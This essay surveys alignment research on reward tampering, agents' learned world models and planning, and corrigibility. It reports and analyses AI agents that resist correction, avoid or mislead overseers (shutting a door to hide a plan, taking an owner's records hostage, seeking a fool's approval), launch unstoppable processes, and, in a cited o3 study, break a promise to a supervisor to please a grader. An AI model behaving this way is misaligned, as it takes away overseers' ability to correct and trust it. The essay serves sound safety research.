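Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. One of the colleagues is Tom Everitt, whose work on reward tampering supplies much of the case for separation. The agent in their theorem is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and can reach any state from any other.

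A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth $n$ is the length of the longest list. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. It makes no assumption about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

An algorithm extracts the model by giving the policy a series of either-or goals and watching what it does. Suppose the grid has a slippery square, and we want to know how often a step to the right from there succeeds. We tell the agent to go to the square, try the step and come back, 100 times. It achieves its goal if *either* the step works at most $r$ times *or* it works more than $r$ times. Both can't happen, so the agent's choice of action shows which one it is pursuing. When $r$ is 0, a good agent pursues "more than $r$". When $r$ is 100,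 it pursues "at most $r$". A perfect agent switches when $r$ reaches the median number of successes, which is about 70 if the step works 70 per cent of the time, so we can infer the probability from the switching point. Doing this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

An imperfect agent switches less precisely. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ the recovered one, then

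$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.7$ and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.20 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could. If the second agent has the same relative success rate on goals of depth 10,001, the bound falls to 0.02. An agent that meets even this low standard on very long goals must therefore have an accurate model.

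Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The recovered models still had low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem has some important gaps when applied to questions about overseers. It requires that every state be reachable from every other, but a rock pushed into a corner of the grid stays there, and a program that encrypts a company's computers is hard to undo. It also allows an agent to know little about unlikely outcomes. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of some effect, the permitted error is more than four times that probability, even for a perfect agent and goals of depth 101. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that learned a single task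 and takes no goal as input, like the Q-learner in the grid. A second theorem shows that a policy that is optimal only for goals about the next state may contain no information about the transition probabilities.

The result also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that it uses the information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

### Planning that nobody designed

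Researchers have examined the internals of a model-free agent to find out whether it plans. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. It played Sokoban as if it were planning, and played better when given extra time to compute. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this type on 250 million steps of play, in levels eight squares wide with four boxes and four targets. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

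They started with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than classifiers that saw only the board, so the network was representing its own future moves. Drawn on the board, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and a route sometimes changes when it turns out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

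Then they tested whether these routes control what the agent does. They built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. Normally the agent takes the short way. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the agent's internal activity on the short route, and the pattern for the first move of the long route. Depending on which of the network's three layers they changed, the agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of levels and pushed the box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. With random patterns of similar size, it walked the long way in 28 to 34 per cent and pushed the box the long way in 4 to 32 per cent.

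Other work on Sokoban networks also finds internal planning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an internal plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered such a network and found that some of its connections encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned transition model. When a planned route fails, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

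This is convincing evidence that model-free training can produce planning, at least in a puzzle that suits it. Sokoban and the network's internal states are both laid out on a grid, which makes plans easier to learn and to find. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in another type of network, but say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The experiments also don't show whether the agent's goal is to put boxes on targets or to get the reward for doing so, because the two always go together in Sokoban.

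### A policy that tracks what pays

Some policies learn to keep track of what earns reward, but not all do. The writer Gwern Branwen gives the example of a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers, where the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. A simple network with no inputs, trained by a policy-gradient method, learns to pull left. If someone swaps the levers after training, the network will keep pulling left forever.

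Now suppose we train a recurrent network by the same method, swapping the levers from time to time and giving it its past rewards as input. If we then freeze its weights and swap the levers again, the network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets no reward, and switches to the other. Swaps are rare, so it takes a few failures before a swap becomes likely. Only the network's internal activity has changed. Training has produced a second learning procedure inside the network, which follows whichever lever currently gives rewards.

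Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) ran experiments of this kind in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) independently developed the same approach in *RL²*. In one of Wang's experiments, a recurrent network was trained on 20,000 two-lever problems of 100 pulls each. Its weights were then frozen, and on new problems it lost less reward than two standard algorithms designed for such problems, though more than the optimal method. In another experiment, the payoffs changed within an episode, and the network adapted faster in episodes where the payoffs changed faster.

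A third experiment used a neuroscience test that distinguishes model-free from model-based choice. One action usually leads to place A and occasionally to place B, and the other action does the reverse. If the agent takes the first action, happens to end up at B, and finds a reward there, a simple model-free learner repeats the action because reward followed it. An agent that knows how the places are connected takes the other action, which is more likely to lead back to B. The network behaved like the agent that knows the connections, although Wang and colleagues had trained it with a model-free algorithm. They note that this pattern has other possible explanations. When they stopped giving the network its past rewards as input, it did no better than chance.

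A recurrent policy could do the same in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Suppose it trains on many versions of the grid in which the reward weights start at different values, and sees the reward from each step. To do well, it has to detect which objects are rewarded and deliver those. If it then crosses the rock tile by accident, it will detect that rocks are now rewarded and push them in, with no further training. It follows $\Theta_t$, the weights in force at each step, much as the standard planner does. Whether it goes to the tile on purpose depends on what it learned about tiles in training. Designers could hide the reward from the policy, but that wouldn't help if the policy can see the weights some other way.

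### Turner's case that reward is not the target

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training on reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward. A policy-gradient update strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. If a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at that moment, so the reward strengthens computations about those. By the time the robot learns that the button causes the reward, its decisions depend on rubbish, and pressing the button doesn't put any rubbish in the bin. Pressing it could also retrain the robot to press buttons instead of binning rubbish, so the robot's present dispositions count against pressing it. This is close to the reasoning behind current-RF optimisation, with learned dispositions in place of a stored formula.

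Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't have to produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness, but most people don't try to maximise theirs.

The claim is narrower than the title suggests. Turner uses "reward optimiser" to mean an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. A coding agent that writes the expected answers into its program to pass a test has exploited a flaw in the task, but hasn't necessarily shown that preference. Turner insists on this distinction in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. The original essay concerns policy-gradient methods, and Turner accepts that a system that explicitly searches for the highest reward does optimise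 it. Steven Byrnes similarly argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a planner with foresight generally has a goal, but that this goal is not generally to maximise the reward signal.

Gwern objects that the essay's scope excludes the agents that matter. A policy-gradient method doesn't itself plan for reward, but it can produce a network that does, as the recurrent network shows. The bandit example shows that a policy can learn to follow a changing reward. But collecting the payoff is the task in the bandit, so the example doesn't show which the policy would pursue if the reward conflicted with another goal that had always accompanied it.

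A more serious objection is that reward and task success constantly diverge in ordinary training. Raters sometimes reward a wrong answer that looks right. When they do, a policy that aims for a high rating does better than one that aims for the right answer, even if nobody touches a reward button. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason training might favour such a policy. Aiming for reward works in every task, so training reinforces it more often than a goal that is useful only for mazes or only for sonnets.

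Turner has since changed part of the argument. The 2022 essay assumed that an agent would learn about the world, and come to value things in it, before it learned what reward was. Language models learn about reward in pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that standard training won't produce one by itself. The prediction would be wrong if a system trained this way chose reward over task completion more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal.

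Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran the most direct test so far of a related question, whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

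| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The method includes the leadership's opposite preference because a model might otherwise follow the grader's taste on the assumption that its developers share it. As training went on, the models also sided more with the grader on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

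These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves a policy indifferent to its grader. They don't refute Turner's prediction, because the models did what they thought the grader rewarded and had no occasion to influence it. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. But an agent whose behaviour tracks its overseer's judgement this closely may need little more to have an incentive to influence that judgement. It would be enough for the agent to pursue approval and be able to change what the overseer approves.

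### Who can see tampering coming

The designs differ most clearly in how they discover tampering. A simple model-free learner has to tamper, by accident or through exploration, before training can reinforce it. If tampering requires twelve particular actions in a row and there are five options at each step, random behaviour will produce it about once in 244 million attempts. A planner whose world model covers what the tiles do and how the reward program uses the weights can find the same sequence by simulating it, then carry it out the first time it acts.

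| Agent in the grid | Has never tried the rock tile | Has tried it and received more reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simple end-to-end policy | Has no reason to go there | Learns to go there |
| Planner with a reward predictor fitted to experience | Has no reason to go there, unless the predictor generalises from other data | Learns to go there |
| Planner that predicts future weights and scores with them | Goes there at the first opportunity | Goes there |
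| Current-RF planner with the reward formula | Rejects the detour | Rejects the detour |
| End-to-end policy that has learned to plan | Depends on what it has learned to pursue | Probably learns to go there |

Foresight therefore makes the standard planner more dangerous than a simple policy. The planner may behave well throughout training and then tamper at the first good opportunity, leaving the overseer no earlier incident to learn from. A model-free learner is more likely to make its first attempts during training, when someone might notice them and remove the opportunity.

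Foresight protects the current-RF planner, because it must predict where a flipped weight leads before it can reject the plan. A simple policy avoids the tile only out of ignorance, and once a few lucky episodes have been rewarded, it has no way to judge the new behaviour as bad. Turner's robot also needs foresight to reject the button, so Turner advises keeping the button away from an agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

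Not knowing how to tamper protects best against tampering that takes a rare and exact sequence of actions, such as rewriting a reward program. It protects much less against flattery. An assistant that produces thousands of rated answers will vary its tone by chance, and some of those answers will please the rater more than they should. Training can reinforce them even if the policy predicts nothing. So an end-to-end policy may be slower than a planner to discover code tampering but quick to pick up ways of influencing the person who rates it.

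The advantage of ignorance also shrinks as policies become more capable. A policy that can pursue long-term goals in unfamiliar settings must know a good deal about the consequences of its actions, and one built on a language model may know about reward programs from its training text. Such a policy can have the standard planner's foresight without the current-RF planner's reason not to tamper. Whether it tampers then depends on what it has learned to pursue, which is what Turner and Gwern disagree about.

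### A hidden model is not a stored objective

Designers might try to make a capable policy safe by finding its hidden world model and applying current-RF optimisation to it. The world model would supply the predictions that the method needs, but designers would still need a way to score the predicted outcomes.

The gap is clear in the extraction algorithm because the person running it chooses the goals. The algorithm works out a world model from a policy and a goal. Richens and colleagues compare this with the older problems of planning, which works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the goal from a policy and a world model. A policy that accepts goals returns an action for each one, but it needn't provide what Everitt and Hutter mean by query access, which is the ability to get a score for an imagined state.

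Designers could try to infer the objective by inverse reinforcement learning, but behaviour in one environment usually isn't enough, because several objectives can fit the same honest behaviour. Designers would have to watch the agent in environments where those objectives conflict, and a capable agent might recognise such a test. Looking inside the network hasn't settled the question either. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning at the end of its capabilities training rejected the common view that the model was simply seeking reward within each episode, and wrote instead that "we can't tell what it is".

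Even a correct guess at the objective wouldn't change how the policy acts. Suppose designers extract a perfect world model from a policy in the grid and combine it with the original reward formula. They could then calculate that flipping the rock weight and delivering a diamond and a rock is worth 0, and use that result to block the policy's action. They could also build a new planner that chooses actions by those scores. That planner would be a factored agent with the protection that current-RF optimisation gives, but the original policy would still choose its actions as before.

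## What happens when the overseer can correct, retrain or stop the agent

A current-RF planner gains nothing by corrupting its objective, but the objective it starts with may be wrong. If the designers made a mistake or the user has changed their mind, the overseer needs to change the weights. Correction and corruption are much the same to a planner that scores every future with its present weights, because both mean that different weights will determine its later actions. Whether it resists correction depends on how it predicts those actions.

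### Guarding the objective against correction

If the user of the grid decides they want rocks after all, the overseer sets off to change the rock weight from $-1$ to $+1$. The agent can still have a diamond in the goal area for eight of the ten scored steps. With the new weight, it will also push in a rock, which will be there for the last five steps. The agent could instead spend one step pushing an obstacle in front of the tile to stop the overseer from reaching it.

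The TI-considering planner that Everitt and Hutter describe accounts for how its own behaviour might change by reasoning backwards from the last step. It works out what it would do at that step for every setting the weights might have by then. It uses the results to work out the step before, and repeats this back to the present, where it picks the action that scores best by its current weights. A TI-ignoring planner instead plans as if its later actions will serve its current weights, whatever happens to them.

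| | TI-considering planner's score | TI-ignoring planner's score | Value to the user, who now wants both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | $8 - 5 = 3$ | 8 | $8 + 5 = 13$ |
| Block the tile | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The TI-considering planner blocks the tile. The TI-ignoring planner leaves the overseer alone, and after the flip it pushes in the rock.

The first planner's reason to interfere follows the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. Its present action affects its weights at the next step, which determine its next action and therefore where the objects end up. It scores that result with its current weights. (Everitt and Hutter draw the agent at each step as a separate player, since its weights may differ between steps, so $A_2$ doesn't count as one of the first player's own actions.) Later weights matter to this planner only because they determine its later actions. It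 therefore has a reason to preserve its current weights, but no reason to replace them with weights that would yield more reward.

Besides the private and state-based assumptions, that conclusion requires the objective to be *uninformative*, meaning that the agent can learn nothing useful about the rest of the world from the objective's later weights. Suppose instead that the rock tile works only while a hidden gate is open. A TI-considering agent might step on the tile just to see whether the weight flips, changing its objective to learn about the gate. The TI-ignoring planner doesn't need this assumption, because the later actions in its plans never respond to the later weights. This removes the arrow $\Theta_2 \to A_2$ and breaks the path.

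In reality the arrow is still there, so the TI-ignoring planner mispredicts its own future, which can lower its score. Suppose the shortest way to the diamond crosses the diamond tile, which would flip the diamond's weight to $-1$, and going round takes one extra step. The TI-considering planner goes round and scores 7. The TI-ignoring planner takes the direct way because it expects to score 8. Once across, it no longer has any reason to deliver the diamond, and it ends up with 0 by its original weights. It also would not protect its weights from a hacker. Designers could add a penalty for walking on the tiles, which would work in the grid, but Everitt and Hutter leave open whether anyone can reliably write such a penalty for a richer environment.

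The false picture may also be hard to maintain, because a world model that learns to predict everything that follows from an action may learn to predict the agent's own later behaviour. A planner that uses those predictions becomes TI-considering, even if nobody intended it. Among learning algorithms, Q-learning tends to make an agent TI-ignoring because it updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best available action next. SARSA, a related algorithm, tends to make an agent TI-considering because it uses the action the agent actually takes next.

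*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), an earlier technical report, adds that a TI-ignoring agent won't resist designers who want to make it TI-considering, but a TI-considering agent will resist the reverse change. A TI-considering agent may also resist upgrades to a reward model, which it may see as a threat to its present objective. Designers who are unsure which kind of agent they want therefore have a good reason to start with the TI-ignoring kind.

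### The expert and the fool

Overseers usually give feedback, from which a reward model infers the weights, instead of changing the weights by hand. Suppose Everitt and Hutter's version of the grid, which has an expert and a fool, contains just one diamond and one rock. Each has a true weight of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The expert reports the true weights, and the fool approves of everything. The reward model uses only the most recent feedback.

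A naive reward learner is a standard planner attached to this reward model, so it scores each future step with the weights the model will have inferred by then. If it asks the fool, it will deliver both objects and collect an apparent reward of $1 + 1 = 2$ per step. The true reward is 2, 0, 0 or $-2$, depending on the true weights, for an average of 0. If it asks the expert, it will deliver only what the expert approves of. The apparent and true rewards then agree, at 2, 1, 1 or 0, for an average of 1. The naive learner asks the fool because the apparent reward is higher. Its incentive to tamper with the feedback follows the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to R_2$, where $D_2$ is the feedback it gets.

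Suppose the current-RF planners start with the designers' guess of $+1$ for the diamond and $-1$ for the rock. Delivering only the diamond is then worth 1 per step. A TI-considering planner predicts that after visiting the fool it would deliver both objects, which is worth 0 by its present weights. After visiting the expert it would deliver both, only the diamond, only the rock, or neither. These are worth 0, 1, $-1$ and 0 by its present weights, an average of 0, so it avoids both the expert and the fool. In a version where the expert and the fool chase the agent, Everitt and Hutter expect it to run from both. If the expert catches it first, it adopts the expert's weights and then flees only from the fool. If the fool catches it first, it flees from the expert.

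A TI-ignoring planner scores its plan at 1 per step whether it visits the expert or the fool, so it has no reason to seek out or avoid either. Without feedback, it acts on the designers' guess, which is worth 0 on average. A Bayesian learner treats the true weights as unknown and the feedback as evidence about them. The fool approves of everything, so the fool's approval doesn't change the learner's beliefs, and delivering either object is still worth 0 on average. The expert's answer is worth 1 per step, so the learner goes to the expert.

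| Agent | Its score per step after the fool | Its score per step after the expert | What it does | Average true value per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive reward learner | 2 | 1 | Seeks the fool | 0 |
| TI-considering current-RF planner | 0 | 0 | Avoids both, and scores itself at 1 | 0 |
| TI-ignoring current-RF planner | 1 | 1 | Neither seeks nor avoids them | 0, or 1 if only the expert reaches it |
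| Bayesian learner | 0 | 1 | Seeks the expert | 1 |

The TI-ignoring planner is the simplest of these that doesn't interfere with its overseer, but it does well only if it receives good feedback. Everitt and Hutter therefore advise making correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback, and prioritising training the reward model over training behaviour.

In another version, the naive learner goes wrong by replacing a hard goal with an easier one. The expert has already told the agent, correctly, that the user wants diamonds. Attempts to collect a diamond succeed a quarter of the time, while attempts to collect a rock always succeed. With two actions left, trying for diamonds twice brings an expected reward of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Asking the fool, who in this version always answers "rock", and then collecting a rock brings 1, so the naive learner does that instead. TI-ignoring, counterfactual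 and Bayesian learners all score this second plan at 0.

Most of the imagined cases outside the grid have the same shape. A robot that finds rocks easier to collect asks its user a leading question to which the answer will almost certainly be "rocks". A program that runs a city learns the residents' wishes from a web form, discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and approves all its own actions. In the 2018 report, a household robot gets its reward from a remote control that works only with its owner's fingerprint and sends its signal over an encrypted channel. The robot leaves the remote alone, takes the owner's vinyl records hostage, and breaks one whenever the reward falls short of the maximum. Securing the channel does little if the person at the other end of it can be threatened. (Decoupled approval, which collects feedback on actions other than the ones the agent takes, addresses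 feedback tampering without a stored objective.)

### Learning that the agent can't steer

Unlike the naive learner, the Bayesian learner can't use its actions to push its conclusions in a direction it has chosen beforehand. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this in two definitions. A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything it might observe, is the same under every policy. The naive learner's process does not meet this definition, because its learned weights will average $(1, 1)$ if it asks the fool and $(0, 0)$ if it asks the expert.

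A learning process can pass the test and still let the agent ask the wrong person. If the fool is replaced with someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to approve of each object, the learned weights average $(0, 0)$ whoever the agent asks, so the process is unriggable. But the naive learner expects 1 per step from either person, so it asks whoever is nearer. If that is the coin-tosser, the true value is 0.

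In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, the agent deliberately exploits an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the *other* side wins. Each reward function still comes up half the time, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

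The stronger property, *uninfluenceable*, requires that the right reward function depend only on the environment and never on what the agent does. Let $\mu$ be the environment the agent is in, $h$ its history of actions and observations, and $\eta$ a rule that assigns reward functions to environments. The process is uninfluenceable if

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

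In an uninfluenceable process, the history serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, with the same expected rewards.

They tested these ideas on a small grid in which an agent learns its career from its parents. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor, minus 0.1 for each step. The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks. A second agent treats the career its mother would name if asked as the correct one. Both agents learned by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each set-up.

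When the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the standard agent learns to walk to its mother and back before it collects the money, for a reward of 9.5. The second agent goes straight to the money and gets 9.9. The detour lowers the reward under either reward function, and the standard agent makes it only to have the answer recorded. When both parents always say "doctor", the standard agent asks neither of them. Its reward function then stays an even mixture of the two careers, so it heads for the money and gets 4.9 by that mixture but $-0.1$ by the correct reward function. The second agent gets 0.9. When each parent's answer is independent and equally likely to be either career, the standard agent asks its father, who is closer. It expects 5.2 but actually gets 2.45, while the second agent gets 5.0.

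The agent's refusal to ask matters most for an overseer. An agent that can foresee an unwelcome correction has a motive to prevent it, and can act on that motive by avoiding the overseer, without lying or being lied to.

Everitt and Hutter describe two ways to build an agent with an uninfluenceable objective. In direct Bayesian learning, the reward for a state is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ stands for the user's true weights. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$ and may never find out how much reward it earned. What protects the overseer is that a Bayesian can't plan to shift its own beliefs in a particular direction. Whatever policy $\pi$ it follows, the belief it expects to have later equals the belief it has now:

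$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\Theta_* = \theta \mid S_{1:m}, D_{1:m}) \mid \pi\big] = P(\Theta_* = \theta).$$

In the diagram, every path from the feedback to a reward runs through the agent's later actions, so the agent can gain from influencing the feedback only by making it more informative. This gives the agent a reason to repair a broken feedback channel, whereas a TI-ignoring agent usually has no reason to do so.

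The drawback is that the designers have to specify a likelihood, $P(D_t \mid S_t, \Theta_*)$, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback in each situation for each possible set of true weights. The agent can't learn this from data, because it never sees $\Theta_*$ and so has nothing to check the feedback against. The likelihood also has to cover every way in which feedback might go wrong, including the effects of leading questions, drugs and flattery. If the designers declare the fool as reliable as the expert, the agent expects the truth from either and asks whichever is nearer. After a visit to the fool, it is certain that it is earning 2 per step when the true average is 0. This result is as bad as the naive learner's, even though the agent had no motive to be misled. Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about the likelihood, so that it at least won't resist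 designers who want to correct it.

A second problem is that an agent that benefits from knowing the overseer's true wishes has a motive to extract them. Everitt and Hutter regard a motive to make feedback more informative as typically desirable. It usually is if the agent only asks questions, but the agent could also get information through forceful interrogation, and their test for tampering incentives wouldn't flag that.

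The other design scores states with a counterfactual reward function. The designers pick a policy they know to be safe, perhaps one trained to modest competence in a simulation. The agent predicts what feedback the overseer *would have given* had it followed that policy, fits a reward function to that feedback, and uses it to score the states its actual plan leads to. If the safe policy only ever meets the expert, the expert's answer determines the reward function, whatever the fool says. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, which the agent could write itself. If it is instead told to maximise what someone *would have* written had nobody switched it on, it can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what that person would have written.

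The imagined feedback comes from a safe policy, so a simple reward model can treat it as accurate. This makes the design less sensitive than direct Bayesian learning to some errors in the likelihood. But the agent still needs a causal model good enough to work out what would have happened under that policy, and it still has an incentive to extract useful information.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, which limits both designs. To make the process uninfluenceable, its designers must settle in advance what counts as evidence, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". An overseer who can revise these definitions later gives the agent a chance to influence the revisions, but without that power the overseer has to get them right the first time.

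### When the overseer's own wishes can change

The Bayesian learner is safe in the grid partly because $\Theta_*$ is fixed before it acts. Suppose instead that the agent can persuade the user to like rocks, and that it scores each step by the user's true wishes at that step. A user who has come to like both objects truly values the result at 2. The agent therefore gains by persuading the user, even though the feedback is honest and the likelihood is correct.

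Carroll, Foote and colleagues study the general form of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They represent a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions with a variable $\theta$, which can change over time and through the AI's actions. Each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function. If no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the designers must choose which reward function counts.

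In their main example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them and scores the first one at $-100$, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at $+100$. A system that maximises Bob's moment-to-moment satisfaction will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks are close to this case, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

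One possible fix is to judge everything by Bob's *initial* preferences. This is the counterpart of current-RF optimisation, and Carroll and colleagues classify Everitt and Hutter's approach this way. It works if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes in them when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing them to him, and to draw him back if he drifts away on his own. Retraining on new feedback may not help, because the system has kept Bob believing in them and he will ask for more.

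Serving a person's initial preferences can even give the system a reason to lead the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it, which is scored as $-10$ per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his initial preferences.

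These results don't directly contradict Everitt and Hutter's, because the definitions differ. Carroll and colleagues find an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes the person compared with the system doing nothing, even if the change is a side effect. The system that shows Bob conspiracy theories based on his initial preferences is scored for showing them, and would score just as high if nothing he saw could affect him. It therefore has no instrumental control incentive over his beliefs. The distinction is real but narrow, because people act on their preferences. For example, an assistant whose objective counts finished poems scores higher if its user likes writing them. The user's later wishes then affect the state through what the user does, so they are no longer private in Everitt and Hutter's sense.

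Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and none of them is satisfactory. Judging by the person's final view gives the system even more freedom to influence them than judging moment by moment, since it can convert Bob in a single step and have him approve in retrospect. Judging by the wishes the person would have had without the system avoids some lock-in, but also stops the system from helping people change for the better. A short planning horizon rules out slow persuasion but not clickbait, which is rewarded at once. The most cautious objective permits only policies that every version of the person likes at least as well as inaction, and for Bob the only such policy is to do nothing. These are toy examples with invented numbers, so they prove that each objective can fail but can't show how often it would.

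### The overseer as part of the environment

Suppose the designers have avoided all of these problems. The planner has the exact reward formula, it ignores changes to its weights, and nobody gives it feedback. The formula doesn't mention the floor, however, and the agent's route to the diamond leads across fresh paint. If the overseer sees this, they will stand in front of the goal area. The world model predicts as much and scores the direct plan at 0. A plan that first spends one step shutting the door, so that the overseer sees nothing, scores 7. The planner shuts the door because of the path

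$$A_1 \to \text{what the overseer sees} \to \text{what the overseer does} \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The weights are not part of this path, so no rule about which weights to use can remove it. The overseer is one more thing in the world that affects where the diamond ends up. If the overseer would never get in the way, the planner would gain nothing by shutting the door. The incentive arises where supervision matters, when the overseer would object to the plan and could act on that objection.

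Whether a TI-ignoring planner takes an intervention into account depends on what the intervention changes. A stop button that replaces the agent's objective with "do nothing" changes its weights, and the planner disregards that change. But a person who blocks the way or takes out the battery changes the state, which every competent planner takes into account. Designers could add a penalty for influencing the overseer, but they would have to specify which influence counts, since an honest warning about wet paint also affects what the overseer does. Carroll and colleagues' comparison suggests that specifying this will be hard.

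An agent can also make the overseer's decision irrelevant without changing the overseer's mind. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that can launch a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. Its current reward function counts diamonds, but it correctly predicts that its user wants only a million, that any more will do harm, and that the user will change the reward function after the first million. Suppose the process will make three million diamonds, and each surplus diamond harms the user as much as each wanted one benefits them. The launch is worth 3 million under the current reward function but minus 1 million to the user, which is worse than making no diamonds.

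A TI-ignoring agent launches the process. It won't resist the later correction, but the correction comes too late to affect the process. A TI-considering agent has the same reason to launch it. It also has a second reason, which is that the process will keep serving the agent's current objective after someone changes that objective in the agent. Similarly, the 2018 report points out that correcting an agent doesn't correct other agents it has built to do part of its work.

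Everitt and Hutter distinguish three properties an overseer might want in an agent, adapting a 2015 definition of corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues. *Tolerance* means having no incentive to prevent corrections. *Maintenance* means having an incentive to keep the overseer able to make them. *Temperance* means having an incentive to avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user may later object to. TI-ignoring agents have tolerance, but for many reward functions they lack maintenance and temperance.

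A Bayesian learner does better with the diamonds. It foresees that the user's later feedback will be evidence about what the user wanted all along, so it has a reason to keep its options open, provided its likelihood is right. For the same reason it may let an overseer stop it, an idea that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017 as the "off-switch game". Suppose the agent has a plan that is worth $+8$ with probability $p$ and $-8$ otherwise, and the overseer, who can stop it, misjudges such plans with probability $e$. Stopping is worth 0. Then

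$$\text{going ahead regardless} = 8(2p - 1), \qquad \text{letting the overseer decide} = 8(p - e).$$

Deferring is worth more than going ahead exactly when $e < 1 - p$, where $e$ is the overseer's chance of error and $1 - p$ is the probability the agent assigns to its plan being bad. With $p = 0.6$ and an overseer who errs 5 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 4.4 and going ahead 1.6. The agent's confidence rises as it learns more about what the user wants. At $p = 0.99$, going ahead is worth more, at 7.84 compared with 7.52 for deferring to the same overseer.

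If the agent's confidence is justified, overriding the overseer benefits the user slightly. But the agent will make the same calculation when its confidence comes from a bad likelihood. It will then treat the overseer as an obstacle, and everything it has learned about what the overseer wants, notices and believes will help it get past them.

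## What planners and model-free learners do when they can tamper

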